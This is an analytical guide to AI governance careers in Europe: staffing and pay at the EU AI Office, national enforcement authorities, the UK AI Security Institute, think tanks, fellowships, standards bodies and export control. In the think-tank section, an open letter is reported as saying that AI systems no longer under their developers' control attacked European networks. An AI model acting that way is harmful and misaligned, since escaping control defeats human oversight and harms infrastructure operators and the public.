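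The Commission also holds internal competitions for people who already work there. One in June 2026 offered 100 places at AD 5 (EU Training, 2026), but contract agents need to check whether they qualify for each competition. The experience should still help those who leave, since think tanks and other organisations around the institutions value it, according to the February 2024 post.

### How many people work there

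*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives the clearest breakdown of the AI Office's staff, from a Commission official: 145 people in six teams, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis, 2026) gives a combined figure of 71 for these two enforcement units, close to the official's total of 72. Press reports from the summer of 2026 can give the mistaken impression that the whole office has 36 employees, or that it had just hired 38 more.

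The figure of 36 comes from Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and covers only the unit that evaluates models, which is very probably the AI safety unit. Earlier in the year, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a Polish MEP that the Office employed more than 140 people. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, more than 40 of them worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. The two counts of the unit may differ because people left in the meantime or because temporary staff were counted differently.

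Soares explained on 30 July that the Commission had only proposed the 38 additional posts at the Office and that they depended on the 2027 budget. A day later, McNeil (2026) wrote in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the EU was expanding the Office with 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies, which sounds as if they were about to start. The 38 posts are probably the same jobs as the roughly 40 in the call, since both sets are for enforcement and depend on the same budget.

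The Office has grown more slowly than it planned. In autumn 2025 it intended to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, to reach about 160, but by the following July it had only 145. The MEP Axel Voss argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 people. They had just over a third of that when the Office gained its enforcement powers. The small team is a problem for the EU, but it also means each new employee is likely to get a lot of responsibility.

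### Pay, delays, nationality and leadership

The AI Office competes for staff with some of the best-paying employers in the world. Its advertised salaries in 2025 ran from $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer, and EU staff pay little tax on them. The Irish MEP Michael McNamara said that people in almost any other sector would consider these salaries good, but that they could not compete with what AI experts earn. Technical employees at the leading companies can easily make more than a million dollars a year. András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, said that rigid pay scales leave little room to offer more. It therefore makes sense for candidates to ask early which grade the Office would offer and to work out the pay after tax. Someone coming from a university may find the offer attractive. An engineer at a large AI company would probably take a big pay cut, so it makes sense to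 decide before applying whether that is acceptable.

Hiring takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applicants can shorten the wait a little by registering in CAST before a suitable vacancy appears. The February 2024 post also recommended taking the CAST test early, which it said takes about two months. But a recruiter normally has to invite the candidate to the test, so taking it early means applying for other contract jobs in the Commission first. It is also sensible to keep applying elsewhere, especially because the AI Office may never contact people whose forms it has stored.

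The Office also tries to balance the 27 nationalities, which slows hiring further. Baneth doubted that any fixed rule required this and thought an unspoken political wish for variety was more likely. Applicants can check whether the Commission considers their country underrepresented to help judge their chances. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that few AI experts are European nationals, and many of those move to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris. Because the jobs require EU citizenship, a technical applicant who has it probably faces much weaker competition than graduates taking the AD 5 tests, although the Commission has not published the number of applicants for the AI Office jobs.

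The Office was also slow to fill leadership posts. About 100 days after its creation, Petropoulos and Reddel complained in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that it had neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser. They warned that the Office would struggle to attract good scientists without a well-qualified adviser, and that the Commission was unlikely to find one among its own staff. Euronews (2025) reported that the adviser's post was still empty in May 2025, although dozens of people had applied.

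The Commission has now filled both posts. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in December, in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, that Delescluse would be the safety unit's first head, a year and a half after the Office was set up. He has two decades of experience in digital policy. The Commission announced Alessandro Abate's appointment as lead scientific adviser in August 2026, some 20 months after applications closed. Abate is an Oxford professor who works on verification, which means proving that a system behaves as its designers intended. So for this post, the Commission did what Petropoulos and Reddel had asked. Bertuzzi also expected further leadership changes after a recent departure. Candidates who get an interview should ask who would manage them and how long that person has been in the job.

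## Working in national governments, think tanks, universities, standards bodies and companies

The AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. National authorities enforce most of the rest, including the bans and the rules for high-risk systems, so every EU country now needs officials who understand AI. In 2020, *AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans* found little reason to work on technology policy in any European country except the UK, partly because the EU dominated regulation in the others. That reason has become weaker because the EU left much of the AI Act's enforcement to national governments.

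### National AI authorities

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that each member state has to appoint two kinds of authority. A notifying authority approves the independent bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these authorities can inspect a provider's documents, data sets and source code, request corrections and impose penalties. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them.

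Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint both kinds of authority, and most missed the deadline. In the spring of 2026 the Commission's list included a contact point for only 8 of the 27 countries, three of them provisional. The list understates progress. It had no entry for Denmark, for example, although the Danish law had been in force since August 2025. The Future of Life Institute found on 17 June 2026 that nine countries had appointed both, twelve had got part of the way and six had appointed neither. Germany was one of the twelve, but its implementing law has been in force since 29 July, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*, so ten countries have probably now appointed both.

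Most governments have given the work to an existing regulator, so a search for jobs at a national "AI authority" can miss the real employer. The table shows who leads, or is due to lead, market surveillance in nine countries. The information dates from June 2026, except for Germany.

| Country | Lead authority | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Agency for Digital Government | Law in force |
| France | Directorate-General for Competition, Consumer Affairs and Fraud Control | Proposed |
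| Germany | Federal Network Agency | Law in force |
| Ireland | Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, with a new National AI Office due to take over | In force |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Law in force |
| Netherlands | Data Protection Authority and State Inspectorate for Digital Infrastructure | Draft law |
| Poland | A new Commission on Development and Safety of AI | Passed by the lower house |
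| Spain | AESIA, an agency for AI supervision | Agency at work, notifying authority only proposed |
| Sweden | Post and Telecom Authority | Proposed |

Some countries divide the work much further. Ireland has 15 market surveillance authorities, and Finland's include the Medicines Agency and the Energy Authority. In bodies like these, knowledge of medicine or energy may matter as much as knowledge of AI.

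In Spain, joining a government agency from outside the civil service can be slow. AESIA, which the government set up in 2023, advertised 19 permanent posts on 1 April 2025 in a competition that was also open to people outside the civil service. In May 2026 the agency published the candidates' final scores for qualifications and experience and invited candidates to interview (AESIA, *Valoración definitiva de méritos fase de concurso y convocatoria de entrevistas*, 2026). It published the list of successful candidates on 25 June. Anyone who had qualified for several posts had three working days to rank them (AESIA, 2026), and the agency awarded the posts on 1 July, fifteen months after advertising them.

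AESIA also fills some posts by *libre designación*, a procedure in which the agency chooses freely among qualified civil servants. AESIA (2025) gave them fifteen working days to apply for one such post, and *Resolución de 10 de agosto de 2026* (2026) opened another round. A Spaniard who wants to work at AESIA may therefore do well to join another part of the civil service first.

In Germany the difficulty is money. The Federal Network Agency took over the main supervision of the EU's law on online platforms in 2024 and of the AI Act and the Data Act in 2026. *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* (Moraht, 2026) reports that the federal government plans no further posts in the agency's services and platforms area, and that the gap between its staff and its calculated needs is now very large. A new legal duty doesn't always create new jobs, so applicants have reason to check an authority's budget as well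 as its mandate.

The timetable favours people who start now. National authorities can already act against banned practices. The rules for most high-risk uses apply only from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2028. By August 2027 each country should have at least one regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies test AI systems under supervision. Someone who joins an authority in 2027 could help decide how it handles its first cases.

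Such a job gives little direct influence over the most advanced models. An official in Bonn may examine a recruitment tool that a German company has built on an American language model, but the AI Office supervises the model itself. In the proposal that led to the AI Omnibus, the Commission also wanted the Office to take over supervision of AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines, and of systems built on the same provider's model. National officials have a voice in Brussels through the AI Board. At its November 2026 meeting, members compared their experience of market surveillance and banned practices, according to Uuk.

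Norwegians can take this route at home. Norway has chosen its Communications Authority to coordinate supervision, although the AI Act did not yet apply there in June 2026.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

The guide's case for working in British technology policy rested on the chance to influence a laboratory such as DeepMind. The government has since created an employer for this kind of work, the AI Security Institute, which it launched in 2023 to study what advanced models can do and what risks they pose. In August 2025 the Institute had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. The EU's AI Office, which has far more legal duties, had about half as many staff at the time.

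The Institute can hire faster partly because it started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million by the Centre for Future Generations' figures, and can pay more than the civil service normally does. The government also deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy, according to its chair, Ian Hogarth. The Institute advertises that it can employ people of nearly all nationalities in many technical roles, while the AI Office can take only EU citizens, so a Swiss or Norwegian machine learning researcher has a much better chance in London than in Brussels. But some roles have tighter nationality rules, and most EU citizens have needed a visa to work in Britain since free movement ended, so it is worth asking about sponsorship early.

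The Institute has hired good people from AI companies, including Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. By autumn 2025, Leung was also advising Prime Minister Keir Starmer. At least two people moved from the AI Office to the Institute that year, and at least one has moved in the other direction.

The main drawback is a lack of legal power. In autumn 2025 Britain had no equivalent of the AI Act, so the Institute's staff could test a model and warn about it but had no such law to enforce against the developer. The Institute will probably suit people who want to do technical research inside government, but those who want to make companies comply with rules will have more legal power in Brussels.

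### Think tanks

*AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans* said that European think tanks probably have little influence. The AI Act has since created a lot of work for those in Brussels. The 2024 post *Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb ’24)* recommended organisations that advise on how to enforce the Act, including The Future Society, the Future of Life Institute and CEPS, a large think tank that covers many areas of EU policy.

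The Future of Life Institute tracks which countries have appointed authorities. The Centre for Future Generations compared the budgets of the British and European offices. At interface, Siddhi Pal studies where Europe's AI experts go. This work gives officials and journalists information that a small regulator may not have time to collect, though it doesn't change laws by itself.

Think tanks also campaign. In November 2026 The Future Society, the French AI safety centre CeSIA and the Swiss think tank Pour Demain published the open letter calling for stronger enforcement of the AI Act. They argued that systemic risk had changed sharply during the year, because the latest models had acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities and AI systems no longer under their developers' control had attacked European computer networks. They also asked the EU to support a Canadian proposal for an international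 Technology Stability Board for AI, and said these measures would benefit European companies. Two MEPs and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them, according to Uuk.

The letter shows that these organisations can find political allies, which is some evidence against the idea that European think tanks hardly matter. But it is weak evidence of influence, because the Commission had already begun to question the companies. The letter can be credited with an effect only if the EU now takes the stronger measures the letter called for.

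Civil society groups have a more formal channel in the AI Act's Advisory Forum, where they join companies and academics in advising the Commission and the AI Board. In November 2026 its members elected two co-chairs for two years. One is Laura Lázaro Cabrera, deputy director of the European branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. *Resources & opportunities for careers in European AI Policy*, an EA Forum list last updated in October 2023, describes such groups as less focused on catastrophic risks but very influential in public debate.

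That list includes junior think tank jobs among its early-career options. For anyone still choosing a master's degree, the February 2024 post suggests Sciences Po, the College of Europe, Oxford or Cambridge. It also describes moving between institutions in Brussels as completely normal. If so, a think tank job there limits later career options less than "AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans" suggests it would in Germany.

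### Fellowships

People without experience or contacts can apply for a fellowship. The EU Tech Policy Fellowship began in 2022 with training, help with job applications and three-month placements. By October 2023 it lasted seven months and took two cohorts a year. Fellows on the placement track did four to six months of paid work, typically at a think tank. Those on the training track studied part-time, through an eight-week online course and a ten-day summit in Brussels.

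Chiara, who works at its successor, Talos, says in *Europe's current role in the global governance of AI* that Talos trains more than 40 fellows a year in two cohorts. That is a lot for a small field, and about as many as the AI Office expects to hire for enforcement in 2027. If most fellows want to work on frontier AI in Brussels, they will compete with each other for a limited number of posts.

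The number of fellows is also a poor measure of the programme's effect, because it doesn't show how many found policy jobs or how many would have found one anyway. A selective programme picks people who are likely to do well without it, so even a high placement rate would overstate its contribution. A fairer test would compare fellows with applicants who only just missed a place.

Chiara asked whether Talos should improve its existing programmes or start a new one, perhaps for technical people who want to move into governance. The AI Office has had trouble attracting technical experts, which is an argument for such a programme. One commenter thought Talos should aim to be the first place organisations look for interns and employees, and that it would need to earn the respect of established EU policy circles to do so. Before accepting a place, applicants should ask which organisation would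 host them, who would pay them and where earlier fellows work now.

### Universities and the Scientific Panel

The guide recommended research partly because it keeps other career options open, and the AI Act has since given academics a way to advise the regulator directly through the Scientific Panel. The Commission selects the panel's members for their up-to-date expertise, and both the AI Office and national market surveillance authorities can ask them for advice. Their tasks include advising on possible safety risks and on which models the EU should treat as especially powerful. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. In November 2026 they met the AI Board and the Advisory Forum to discuss how the three bodies could work together.

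Established researchers can realistically aim for a seat on the panel, but students can hardly plan a career around it. For younger academics, a job at the AI Office or the AI Security Institute is a more practical link to policy. Both have hired researchers for technical work.

GovAI and the Future of Humanity Institute, both mentioned in "AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans", are no longer part of Oxford. GovAI became an independent nonprofit, and the university closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024. The guide had named the Future of Humanity Institute as a place where formal credentials mattered less than elsewhere. But its closure is a reason to take credentials seriously, because a doctorate keeps its value with other employers when an institute closes.

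### Technical standards

The guide did not specify who does the work in standards bodies. Outside experts do most of the drafting of standards for the AI Act in JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. These two organisations are associations of national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. A newcomer normally joins the AI committee of a national body first, and that body can then nominate them to a JTC 21 working group. Employers usually pay for the experts' time, which gives large companies an advantage. A researcher or campaigner needs an employer or a grant to cover what can be years of meetings.

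The people who write standards help to decide what companies have to do in practice under the AI Act, because the Act sets its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. If a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has requested and published in its Official Journal, regulators presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

The harmonised standards for the AI Act have taken much longer than planned. Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* shows that the Commission asked for them in May 2023, and that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The first standard, on quality management for providers of AI systems, came out in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

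This delay has made the advice in the February 2024 post out of date. Its author expected the discussion to last about another year and thought standards work useful only for people who could join immediately. Nearly three years later, most of the drafting is unfinished. The work that matters more to readers worried about advanced AI has not started, because by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points companies to the Code of Practice instead, but following the Code does not give them the presumption of compliance that following such standards would. Someone who gains experience in JTC 21 now would be well placed if the Commission requests these standards. But that request may never come, or they could spend years on quality management without working on the questions they care about.

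### Company policy teams, ASML and Dutch export control

The guide named OpenAI and DeepMind as the best employers for policy work at AI companies. It predicted that contacts would matter a great deal there because the companies were young and informal, and that credentials would become more important as they grew. People could enter from either the technical or the policy side.

The AI Act has since given these companies more to do in Europe. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the Code of Practice, and complying with it requires continuing dialogue with the AI Office. Providers of general-purpose models also need people who can keep documentation ready, answer formal requests for information and explain safety incidents. These tasks create work for lawyers and evaluators as well as lobbyists. Smaller European firms are also represented on the Advisory Forum, whose other co-chair,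 Catarina Santos Nunes, is the chief operating and compliance officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese AI analytics company.

As Langosco suspected in 2019, employees who present a company's position to officials can seldom change it. Compliance work may offer more influence, because the person who prepares a risk assessment can sometimes raise a problem before release, but that influence depends on whether managers listen. "AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans" also predicted that moving between companies and government would be harder in continental Europe than in the United States, because people there view such moves with more suspicion. They are possible, since the AI Office has hired from Google.

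The February 2024 post adds an option missing from the guide. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Developers need huge numbers of these chips to train leading models, so control over the machines gives governments some control over who can build those models. The post suggests working up through ASML's policy team, joining another European supplier such as the optics maker Carl Zeiss, or joining the part of the Dutch government that restricts exports of ASML's machines.

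ASML earns money by selling machines, so its policy staff may have to argue against restrictions they personally support. Officials in The Hague help apply the restrictions and can advise ministers on changing them, although pressure from Washington and Beijing limits what the Netherlands can decide alone. The ministry therefore looks like the better choice for a Dutch citizen who believes that control over chips is one of the best ways to govern AI. It is also an exception to the guide's view that technology policy in smaller European countries has little to offer.
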